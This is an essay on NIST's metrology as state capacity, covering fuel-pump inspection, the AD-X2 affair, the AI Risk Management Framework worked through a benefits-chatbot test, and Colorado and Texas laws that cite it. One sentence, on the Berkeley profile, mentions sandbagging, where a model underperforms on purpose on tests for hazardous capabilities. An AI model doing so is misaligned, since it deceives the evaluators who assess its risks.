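# NIST's measurement science and the AI Risk Management Framework as state capacity

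## Why measurement counts as state capacity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement laboratory. Its scientists maintain the country's reference units, develop test methods and write technical guidance, most of which is voluntary. NIST cannot fine a company, license a product or take one off the market, yet it does a large part of the federal government's work on artificial intelligence. It wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI systems, and it houses CAISI, a centre that tests advanced AI models. This work might make the government better able to govern AI, or it might become a substitute for governing. Evidence on what measurement does for a state, which is much older than AI, can help tell which.

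### State capacity and regulatory capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, which takes expertise, staff, money and information. The idea owes much to political sociology, especially the distinction between despotic and infrastructural power in *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984). Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without negotiating with anyone outside the state. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and put decisions into practice across the whole territory. A Roman emperor could have anyone within reach killed on a whim, but he had no means of taxing income at source. Modern democracies have much more infrastructural power than he did, and much less despotic power.

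Mann's list of techniques that built up infrastructural power includes literacy, fast communication, a central division of labour, and coinage together with weights and measures, which let people trade under the state's ultimate guarantee of value. He adds that none of these techniques belongs to the state alone, and that none necessarily shifts the balance between a state and the society around it. This matters for NIST because a company can also own a good laboratory. *State Capacity as Power* (2016) objects that Mann never explicitly defines power, and treats state capacity as a form of political power that states project through resources. This version is easier to check because one can see whether a state has the people, budget and data.

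Regulatory capacity is the narrower ability to write, apply and enforce binding rules. Measurement plays a part in each step. A limit on lead in drinking water means nothing unless someone can measure the lead in a given glass, get the same answer in Maine as in Arizona, and defend that answer against the water company's own chemist. A state that cannot measure something this way can still ban it outright, prescribe procedures, or require "reasonable" care and let courts decide what that means. But it will often have to take the regulated company's figures on trust, and it will struggle to show that anyone has broken a rule.

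### From a fuel pump to a courtroom

Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to make measurements that are comparable between places and have a stated uncertainty. For example, fuel pumps in different places should measure the same gallon, within a known margin of error.

Selling fuel by the gallon requires a fixed definition of the gallon. According to NIST's *How Do You Measure Fuel at the Gas Pump?*, at least eight definitions existed before 1901, and a gallon of wine might differ from a gallon of ale. The gallon is now 231 cubic inches for any liquid. To check a pump, a state or local inspector pumps fuel into a prover, a vessel of precisely known volume, until the pump's display reads five gallons, then compares that reading with the amount in the prover. The prover can be trusted only because a state metrologist has calibrated it against a laboratory standard, which other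 metrologists have compared with a higher one.

Metrologists call a measurement result traceable when it has that chain behind it. Under the international definition, which NIST has adopted as policy, documented calibrations connect the result to a reference without a gap, and each calibration adds to the uncertainty. Traceability is a property of the result, so an instrument is not traceable merely because it was once sent to a good laboratory.

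The uncertainties add up in a particular way. Suppose, with invented figures, that the calibration of the prover contributes an uncertainty of 0.3 cubic inch and the inspector's reading of the liquid level contributes 0.4. If the two errors are independent, metrologists combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 cubic inch.

Doubling this gives a range of plus or minus 1 cubic inch, which should contain the true value about 95 times in 100. The law's allowance for error is a separate number. For a pump in use, NIST's *Everything you want to know about Commercial Retail Motor Fuel Dispensers* gives it as 1 cubic inch plus another for each gallon, or 6 cubic inches on a five-gallon test, about half of one percent. A newly installed pump is allowed half that error. With the invented uncertainty above, a pump that delivers 9 cubic inches too little has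 clearly failed, while one that delivers 6.5 too little may or may not have. Metrologists can supply the uncertainty, but how much error to allow a seller is a decision about fairness and cost that measurement can't settle.

The tolerance comes from NIST's Handbook 44, which sets out requirements for commercial measuring devices but has no legal force by itself. NIST (2025) notes that many state and local authorities, and some federal ones, adopt the handbook. The model state law that NIST (2026) publishes adopts it by citation in a few lines. In states that have enacted that law, every filling station must meet requirements published by an agency without regulatory powers. Inspectors typically come at least once a year, and a pump that passes gets a dated sticker and may stay in use.

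Sometimes the reference is a substance instead of a vessel. NIST's *Standard Reference Material 2894* is a pack of five glass ampoules of alcohol in water, at a nominal 0.1 percent by mass, for calibrating the instruments that measure alcohol in blood. NIST chemists certify the concentration from the weights of the ingredients and from two kinds of chemical analysis. In a drink-driving case, the defence can ask how the laboratory knows that its instrument is accurate. A laboratory that has used these ampoules can produce its calibration records, and the argument then turns to how one blood sample was handled and how large the uncertainty is, rather than whether alcohol in blood can be measured at all.

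### A laboratory without regulatory powers

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. It is part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, testimony given to Congress in 2023 on behalf of NIST's AI programme, Elham Tabassi called NIST a non-regulatory agency and credited its open, collaborative work for the trust that companies and governments place in its guidelines. Because NIST doesn't regulate firms, they may well show it things they would hide from an inspector.

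NIST is also small. Around 2024, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counted about 3,400 staff and 2,700 guest researchers at the agency, which received less than half a percent of federal research and development money. IFP described leaking ceilings that damaged equipment and AI companies that offered several times a government salary. It was arguing for a charitable foundation to support NIST, so it had reason to emphasise the agency's problems, but it could also cite congressional auditors, who found that fewer people were applying for NIST's most specialised posts.

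American law gives standards written outside government an unusually large role. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus standards bodies. These are mostly private organisations where companies, officials and other experts negotiate a common text. An agency may decline to use such a standard if it would conflict with the law or be impractical, but must explain why. Circular A-119, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, lists the attributes these bodies must have: openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process, and consensus, defined as general agreement rather than unanimity. NIST coordinates the policy across government.

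Circular A-119 limits the preference for voluntary standards by leaving it to the regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much protection the public should get. Outside standards mainly supply the method, such as how to take a sample or run a test. The 1995 Act also does not automatically favour a document that NIST writes itself, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, because NIST is not a voluntary consensus body. Some other law or contract has to give the framework force.

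### The AD-X2 affair

In 1953 the Bureau's director lost his job over a car-battery additive. The Bureau had no enforcement powers, but it tested products for agencies that did, chiefly the Post Office, which pursued mail fraud, and the Federal Trade Commission, which pursued false advertising. This testing was a sideline that accounted for $25,000, or 0.05 percent, of the budget in 1952, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's official history.

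The Bureau's chemists had tested battery additives since 1919 and never found one that helped. In 1931 they issued a circular that dismissed all of them without naming brands. Jess Ritchie, a Californian who sold an additive called AD-X2, insisted his was different. Analysis showed it was mostly sodium and magnesium sulfates, like many before it. But Ritchie had a thick file of letters from satisfied customers, and he took them to Washington.

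Allen Astin, the director, tried to settle the matter in 1952 with a test that Ritchie helped design. The staff treated a randomly chosen half of the batteries, and only Astin knew which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's people then inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Astin later said that if the staff had treated every battery, they would have had the same experience as the happy customers. *Political currents* (Martin, 2025) points out that the instructions for AD-X2 told users to clean the posts, top up the fluid and charge slowly, and those steps can revive a weak battery without an additive.

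Ritchie rejected the result because of an unwritten detail about when to add water. In December a Senate committee on small business released tests from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as proof that AD-X2 worked. Its press release left out a comment by an MIT team member, who could not connect the effects with any benefit in normal use. When the Bureau's staff repeated the work, they could confirm only one of the eight findings: treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging, but only in very dilute acid.

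On 24 February 1953 the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail marked "Fraudulent". Three days later it suspended the order, at the request of Sinclair Weeks, the new secretary of commerce. Weeks's department stopped the Bureau from sending out information on battery additives and, on 24 March, asked for Astin's resignation. Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau had not been objective enough, because it ignored "the play of the market place".

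As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, including some who worked on guided missiles. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to let the Academy review the battery tests unless Astin stayed on in the meantime. Weeks relented on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect, and fully reinstated him in August. In October the Academy's committee called the Bureau's battery testing excellent and found that AD-X2 had no merit.

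None of this stopped the sales. The Post Office cancelled its order in August for want of proof that Ritchie meant to deceive anyone. In 1955 a hearing examiner at the Federal Trade Commission decided that the users' testimony counterbalanced the scientific evidence, and in 1956 the commission dismissed its complaint. (The Bureau, meanwhile, had put AD-X2 into three of six cells in its own power supply and left them running. After ten and a half years the treated cells had 3.5 percent of the capacity of the others.)

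The Bureau was right and eminent outsiders confirmed its finding, but two regulators still could not enforce it, so regulatory capacity takes more than correct measurement. Scientific independence also took more than being right. No law protected Astin, who served at the president's pleasure. He survived because the Academy could withhold its review, the Bureau's official visiting committee took his side, and his staff could get better-paid jobs elsewhere. Martin calls the outcome a political and institutional victory that did not depend on the strength of the scientists' factual claims. NIST's account supports this by placing the reinstatement two months before the Academy's verdict, but Martin dates both to October.

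Weeks was also partly right. The Bureau did not regulate companies, but its findings could get a small firm barred from using the mail. When a senator pressed him on this, Astin replied that "we are a fact finding organization", but conceded that people might see publishing its data as indirect regulation. A second outside committee recommended that the secretary share responsibility for policy on commercial product tests, to keep the Bureau out of politics. The Bureau kept control over its conclusions but eventually gave up such tests.

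### Two claims and four questions

Critics of voluntary standards argue that they substitute for regulation. In their view, officials can cite a published framework as evidence that they have acted, companies can cite it as evidence of good conduct, and pressure for binding rules fades. They also object that the government's few experts spend years on documents that anyone may ignore.

The opposing claim is that voluntary measurement work builds the capacity to regulate. Nobody can write a workable rule about something they cannot define or test. Voluntary work lets a government hire people, settle terms and find out which methods fail before a legislature passes a law. The legislature can later cite the result, as the states did with Handbook 44.

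Each claim could be true of a different programme, or of the same programme at different times. Four questions help to separate the claims in each of the cases that follow.

1. Does the work produce knowledge the state lacked? The blind test of AD-X2 did. A document that collects what companies already do may be useful to other companies and still tell the government little.
2. Does it leave staff and money in place? A method that only a departed contractor understood is of little use to the next regulator.
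3. Is it independent? This covers pressure from ministers and from the companies under study, and it includes the freedom to choose what to test as well as what to conclude.
4. Can an enforceable duty rest on it? A tolerance of 6 cubic inches can carry one, because an inspector can show that a pump exceeds it. The AD-X2 findings could not support the fraud order, however good the chemistry, because the order depended on what Ritchie intended and the Bureau had measured only his batteries.

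## The AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile

NIST's best-known work on AI began with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, now part of the U.S. Code (2021). Congress gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to develop a "voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI and told the director to keep it up to date.

### How NIST made the framework

NIST began in July 2021 with a request for information, a list of questions that anyone may answer, and held a workshop in October. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) gives the dates of the later steps: a concept paper in December 2021, a first draft before a workshop in March 2022, a second draft before another that October, and version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST completed the Playbook, an online collection of suggested actions, that March. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240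 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. Their comments are still on NIST's website.

NIST changed the framework during drafting. In the concept paper, it considered "implementation tiers", which its older Cybersecurity Framework uses to grade how rigorous an organisation's risk management is. The first draft, on which the consultancy Avanade commented, left the tiers out, with a note that NIST might restore them if people found them helpful. Version 1.0 has no tiers, so it gives organisations no official scale for rating themselves. In its comments on the second draft, the American Civil Liberties Union applauded NIST for changes that reflected feedback on the first (ACLU 2022).

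All this gave the government a public record of what companies and their critics considered good practice, but little new knowledge about how often or how badly AI systems fail.

### Four functions and seven characteristics

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness. The characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST leaves users to settle such conflicts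 according to the values at stake.

The working part of the framework divides risk management into four functions, then into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | Subcategories | What an organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff and plans for risks from suppliers |
| Map | 18 | Describes the system's purpose, users, limits and likely effects |
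| Measure | 22 | Tests the system for the seven characteristics and tracks risks over time |
| Manage | 13 | Decides whether to go ahead, responds to the risks and prepares for failures |

Each subcategory describes an outcome. MAP 1.5, for example, is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST does not intend the list as a checklist. An organisation may use only some of the subcategories, and once it has a governance structure, it may carry out the functions in any order.

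### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular use, industry or technology. NIST finished version 1.0 of the framework two months after ChatGPT's release, and an appendix listed "the challenging risks related to generative AI" among the problems that earlier guidance could not handle. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden called for a companion document on generative AI, and NIST published the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024.

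The generative AI profile covers twelve risks, which are confabulation (false content stated confidently); help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content; loss of data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias and homogenisation; poor arrangements between people and AI, such as relying too much on a system; damage to information integrity, including disinformation; weaknesses in information security; infringement of intellectual property; and problems with components from suppliers. NIST suggests more than 200 actions in response (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*), each under one of the framework's functions. Under MEASURE 2.5, it warns against judging a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. Under GOVERN 1.3, it tells organisations to set minimum thresholds for performance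 and review them before approving deployment, but it does not propose any figures.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but this did not withdraw the framework or the profile.

### A chatbot in a benefits office

Suppose a state benefits office wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions about eligibility and deadlines. Staff test it with 300 questions and find that 18 of the answers (6%) are false.

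The office does some of the work before the test. It has a procedure for deciding how much risk management the chatbot needs, based on the office's risk tolerance (GOVERN 1.3), and it writes that tolerance down, say as at most 5% false answers (MAP 1.5). Its executives take responsibility for the decisions (GOVERN 2.3). MAP 2.3 covers the design of the test, including whether the questions are representative and whether the score captures what matters. Someone given a false appeal deadline can lose the benefit, which is much more serious than the nuisance of being told the wrong opening hours.

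During the test, staff follow MEASURE 2.1 by recording the questions, the scoring method and the tools. MEASURE 2.3 calls for conditions similar to real use, so if claimants misspell words or write in Spanish, the test questions should include misspellings or Spanish. Under MEASURE 2.5, staff must show that the chatbot is valid and reliable and note where their results might not apply.

NIST also wants test results to come with measures of uncertainty. For a rate like this one, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

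(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.06, n is the number of questions, 300, and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence level. The interval runs from about 3.8% to 9.3%. It accounts only for random sampling error, assuming the 300 questions are a random sample of what claimants will ask, and not for badly chosen questions or staff who mark a wrong answer as right.

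Under MEASURE 2.6 the office should show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. It can't, because the 5% limit lies inside the interval, so the true rate could be above or below it. Executives must still decide under MANAGE 1.1 whether to go ahead. MANAGE 1.3 lets them mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk, and they might choose to pass every question about deadlines to a clerk. Under MANAGE 1.4 they document the risks that remain for users, and under MANAGE 2.4 they make sure someone has the means and the duty to switch the chatbot off.

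The office now has a test, a record of it, and a decision that named people have to answer for, which is much better than installing the chatbot because the vendor gave a good demonstration. But the office set the 5% limit itself. If the executives had chosen 10%, the chatbot would have passed, since the whole interval lies below that. And because users may carry out the framework's functions in any order, the executives could have chosen 10% after seeing the result.

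The office also used its own test questions and correct answers. Unlike fuel inspectors, it had no common reference to check against, so its 6% result is not traceable, even though its uncertainty is stated. Two benefits offices that write their own questions might get 3% and 6% from the same chatbot, and nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the questions.

NIST could in principle supply a set of benefits questions with certified answers as a reference, as it does with ampoules of alcohol for blood tests. The set would be harder to maintain than an ampoule, because benefit rules differ between states and change often, and because developers could train a chatbot on the questions once they were public.

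### Why the framework has no thresholds

NIST acknowledges that AI risk is hard to measure and lists seven difficulties, including opaque systems, risks from a supplier's software, and laboratory results that differ from what happens in real use. It reports a lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" and warns that people can oversimplify metrics or game them. AI systems are also hard to compare with people because they do different tasks and do them differently. The benefits office would have this problem if it wanted to know whether 6% is worse than its own clerks' rate. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is high or low.

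Elham Tabassi explained in the interview *AI Risk Management* that NIST wanted a shared and measurable understanding of trustworthiness "because if you cannot measure it, you cannot improve it". The framework fits that purpose awkwardly, because it was more a plan for measurement than a set of measurements. NIST also left for later work the question of whether using the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

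NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because acceptable risk depends on the application, the organisation and the law, and changes over time. Organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no established guidelines exist. NIST writes that development and deployment should stop when a system presents unacceptable risk, such as when severe harm is already occurring, but in less clear cases someone still has to decide whether the risk is unacceptable.

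Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, objects that an organisation can comply fully with the framework and still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. He contrasts the framework with aviation, where a regulator decides whether an aircraft may fly. He proposes that an assessor score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The system may operate only if its lowest score reaches a threshold, so a high score for risk presumably means that the risk is low. For uses that could endanger people, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold.

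The benefits office example supports his objection, and "comply in full" is if anything too generous, because users of the framework may choose which parts to apply. Dhiman notes that there is no certification either. But Saparning's formula leaves each jurisdiction to set the threshold for each field, so his scheme moves the decision from the company to a public authority without making it any easier. An authority could already set a threshold with the framework today, by ordering benefits offices to keep false answers below 5% and to test the answers in a specified way.

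NIST has good reasons for leaving thresholds to users in a general document. No single error rate would suit benefits advice, film recommendations and cancer screening, and a laboratory without regulatory powers is poorly placed to decide how many claimants may get false advice. These are weaker reasons for having no thresholds anywhere, since NIST publishes tolerances for fuel pumps and state legislatures decide whether to make them law. They are weaker still as reasons for having no common test, because designing one is ordinary work for a measurement laboratory and doesn't commit anyone to an acceptable error rate.

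*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, adds guidance under the framework's subcategories for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It lists nine priority steps as a minimum. For example, developers should set thresholds for unacceptable risk under MAP 1.5, have teams attack the model to find dangerous capabilities under MEASURE 1.1, and check all the priority steps before each major decision to continue under MANAGE 1.1. They should also track important risks that they can't yet measure. The current version has more on sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on tests for hazardous capabilities.

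With such a minimum, an outsider can more easily tell when a developer has skipped something. But the developer still chooses its own thresholds. The Berkeley profile is also as voluntary as NIST's, and it is more useful to the company that built the model behind the chatbot than to the benefits office.

Some parts of the framework, as it stands, could therefore support an enforceable duty. An inspector could check that the benefits office kept its test questions, wrote down a tolerance and had an executive approve the chatbot. But the inspector could not use the framework to show that 6% is too many false answers.

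### Revision by instruction

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, gave NIST several tasks. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), one of them is revising the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

Version 1.0 of the framework contains neither the word "misinformation" nor the phrase "climate change", although MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of AI models. It does address diversity, in GOVERN 3, which is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The first subcategory calls for diverse teams, and NIST counts disciplines and experience as diversity along with demographics. The second covers people's roles in overseeing AI systems, so simply deleting the category would remove some of NIST's guidance on human oversight. Removing these subjects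 from the Generative AI Profile would take out more, since information integrity and environmental impacts are two of its twelve risks, but NIST's notice mentions only the framework.

NIST had not published a revised framework by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan, and its website still listed the revision as in progress. Meanwhile, it has started work on a profile for critical infrastructure. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the concept note is dated 7 April 2026 and the profile will guide operators towards specific practices. A profile for one sector would be well suited to common tests and even thresholds, because its users face similar hazards and often share a regulator.

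On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term implies no particular level of ability, since for now it covers whatever the existing statute defines as AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, and that the order cites no consultation except a poll on the president's social media account. About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

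NIST changed the title of its main AI page the next day. The staff who work on AI guidance and standards now belong to one of six technical divisions in the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, according to NIST's *SI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division* page. Work on the framework therefore still has an institutional home, despite the renaming. Earlier documents keep their wording, so the AI RMF keeps its name. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), warns that federal terms may drift away from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. Such drift would work against NIST's aim of providing a common language for AI risk.

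The change of name is mostly an inconvenience. The instruction to delete subjects matters more, because the framework has no legal force of its own and owes much of its authority to the way NIST wrote it. In an appendix, NIST pledged that the framework would be "consensus-driven" and that everyone with a stake would have the chance to contribute. It also promised regular updates through an open process and a formal review with outside input by 2028. These commitments go further than the statute, in which Congress required NIST to collaborate with public and private organisations on the framework. Congress used the phrase "consensus-based processes" in a U.S. Code provision about other standards.

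An elected administration may reasonably set priorities for an agency in its own Commerce Department. The plan also incorporated feedback from more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026), though these were about AI policy at large. Workforce diversity is a matter of policy, so the instruction doesn't suppress a measurement. In this respect it is milder than the AD-X2 affair, when a secretary of commerce tried to remove the Bureau's director after an unwelcome test result.

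But the Bureau's chemists had a blind test that an outside committee could check. GOVERN 3 has no such evidence. Its standing comes from the agreement of the people who took part, and the instruction settles this point in advance, whether or not they agree. NIST could limit the damage by publishing a draft, taking comments on all of it, including the deletions, and listing each change in the version table it promised in 2023. If it skips those steps, companies will have good reason to treat the next version as one administration's work and to expect the next administration to rewrite it.

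## What happens when laws refer to voluntary standards

A company can ignore the AI RMF until a law, a contract or a court gives it a reason not to. This can happen in four main ways.

A legislature can require companies to run a risk programme and name the framework as the benchmark. It can also offer a safe harbour, which protects a company that followed the framework. Some safe harbours are presumptions, where the court assumes the company behaved properly until the other side proves otherwise. Others are affirmative defences, where the company must prove it qualifies.

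A government can also make compliance with a document a condition of its contracts. A contract clause obliges many American defence contractors to follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements for sensitive information. The government can sue a contractor that falsely claims to comply.

Courts can also give a voluntary standard legal weight without legislation. In a negligence case, either side can offer a published standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but the court need not accept it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tug owners had lost barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be careless. A court could likewise find a company negligent even if it had followed the AI RMF.

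### Colorado's first AI law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) combined a required programme with a defence. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially affect decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and other important services. Developers of these systems and companies that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour them because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic.

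An employer that screened job applicants with AI, for example, would have needed a risk programme that was "reasonable considering" the latest version of the AI RMF, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. Whether the programme was reasonable would also have depended on the employer's size and the sensitivity of its data. The employer would have had to assess the system's impact every year, list the metrics it used, and check that the system was not discriminating.

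The act protected companies in two ways. A company that carried out its duties under the act was presumed to have used reasonable care, and the AI RMF mattered to this presumption only because the risk programme was one of those duties. The act also provided an affirmative defence that named the AI RMF directly, but following the framework was not enough to qualify. A company had to discover and cure a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, otherwise comply with both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 or with an equivalent framework, and prove all this to the attorney general.

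It is hard to see how a court would have decided whether a company was "in compliance with" the AI RMF, since users may choose which of its 72 subcategories to apply. Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to establish because outside auditors can certify an organisation against it, although they certify its management system and not the error rate of its products. The "reasonable considering" test suits a flexible framework because a court can ask whether the employer had a good reason to skip part of it.

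The legislature also tied state law to future federal revisions by citing the framework's latest version. If the act had survived, a Colorado employer might have had to judge its anti-discrimination programme by a framework from which NIST, on the White House's instruction, had removed references to diversity, equity and inclusion. The attorney general could have designated another framework, but only as an alternative to NIST's.

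### Repeal before the start date

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 with a letter expressing concern about its effect on the industry and about a patchwork of state rules, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. In August 2025 legislators moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024, later updated).

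In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement, and a federal court temporarily barred it. On 14 May Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the whole act before any company had to run the risk programme or any court interpreted the defence.

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the provisions the legislature removed: the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. The governor's working group had already proposed dropping the risk policy, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST.

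From 1 January 2027 the employer in the example must instead tell applicants that it uses an automated tool. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and request a review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a trained person with authority to change the decision. Developers must describe their tools' uses and known limitations, and developers and the employer must both keep records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation he considers fixable, unless it was knowing or repeated. Complying with the new law is not a defence under any other law, including Colorado's existing ban on discrimination.

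These duties are narrower and easier to enforce. An investigator can check whether a letter went out within 30 days much more easily than whether an employer took reasonable care. But the old act made companies look for discrimination across all their applicants. A letter to a rejected applicant explains only her case, so she can't tell from it whether the tool rejects women twice as often as men. A developer that never tests for such disparities will also have fewer "known" limitations to disclose.

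Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" and himself perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the risk-management duties that the new law dropped as burdensome, and attributes the change partly to extensive industry pushback. EPIC regards the same duties as important safety and testing requirements, and objects that many likely users of these tools are exempt from the remaining requirements.

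Business groups and advocacy groups were each divided over the bill. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), witnesses for the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability coalition and the Colorado Technology Association supported it at a Senate hearing on 5 May. Consumer Reports, several labour advocates and the state chamber of commerce wanted amendments, and the record lists no opponents. It doesn't give witnesses' reasons, so the civil rights groups may have thought the risk programmes were worth little, or preferred a weaker law to one that a court had already frozen.

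The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 and assumed it would need an extra 0.4 of a post to implement the new law. With so little extra staff, the department could hardly have audited risk programmes across the state's employers, lenders and landlords, and it may struggle even to check the notices.

### Voluntary standards in Colorado's new rules

The dispute over the AI RMF has continued in the rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for safe harbours or presumptions of compliance for businesses that follow recognised frameworks such as the AI RMF. This would be bad for applicants, because the new duties are mostly notices, corrections and human review, and a company can apply large parts of the AI RMF without notifying anyone.

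The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) do rely on other voluntary documents. The August draft requires companies to follow generally recognised standards for making online notices accessible to people with disabilities, such as version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. For chatbots, it requires methods of measuring suicide risk that researchers have tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity, such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale.

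Colorado law still refers to outside standards. These are easier to use in law than the AI RMF because their content is more definite. Someone can test a web page against the guidelines and find that it fails, and a clinician can check how often a questionnaire misses people at risk.

Crenshaw objected that naming version 2.2 would fix the legal duty while good practice changed, and asked that the law instead cite whichever version was current, or an equivalent. But the AI RMF illustrates the risk of citing the current version, because the publisher can then change what the law requires without the state's agreement. A citation to a fixed version can become outdated, but the state decides when to update it.

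Businesses and consumer groups both remained unhappy in October. The Chamber complained that the attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them or making the promise binding (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

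### The Texas defence

Texas's HB 149, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy AI systems with certain aims, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. A disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group, is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate.

Section 552.105(e) of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) protects a defendant that discovers a violation of Chapter 552 in one of four ways. Three are feedback, testing, and following guidelines from state agencies. The fourth is an internal review process, which counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

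Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* reads the clause more generously, as protecting a defendant that substantially complied with the profile. The wording does not support this, because the company must still discover the violation. The profile also adds little, since a company that finds the problem through testing doesn't need it. The chapter covers more than generative AI, so a company with a simple scoring tool would have to rely on a document written for chatbots and image generators, or find another framework. Texas requires only that other frameworks be recognised, whereas Colorado accepted them only if they were at least as strict as its act.

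This defence is an odd answer to a charge of bad intent. A company might discover through internal review that a rogue team had built a tool to exclude older applicants, but managers who ordered the tool would already know. As with AD-X2, measurement can show what a product does without settling what its maker intended.

Courts may also rarely hear the defence, because the attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing and cannot sue a company that fixes the violation, documents the fix and changes its policies where necessary. The chance to fix violations is therefore the more important protection. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* suggests that other states may still copy the arrangement.

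### Precedents in cybersecurity and Europe

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has a longer record than its AI Risk Management Framework. President Obama ordered it in 2013, after a bill on the security of critical infrastructure failed in the Senate, and NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2017 President Trump required federal agencies to use it. The framework itself remained voluntary for private operators of infrastructure such as power plants and waterworks.

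In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how much those operators used the framework. The responsible agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and had taken initial steps to do so in four more. For 11 sectors they could not identify any improvements from its use. The best figure came from 146 water utilities that had asked for help and increased their use of recommended controls by about 32%. But utilities that ask for help may be unusually keen to improve, and the figure doesn't show how many attacks the controls prevented. Agencies told GAO that the framework's voluntary nature was one obstacle to measuring its use.

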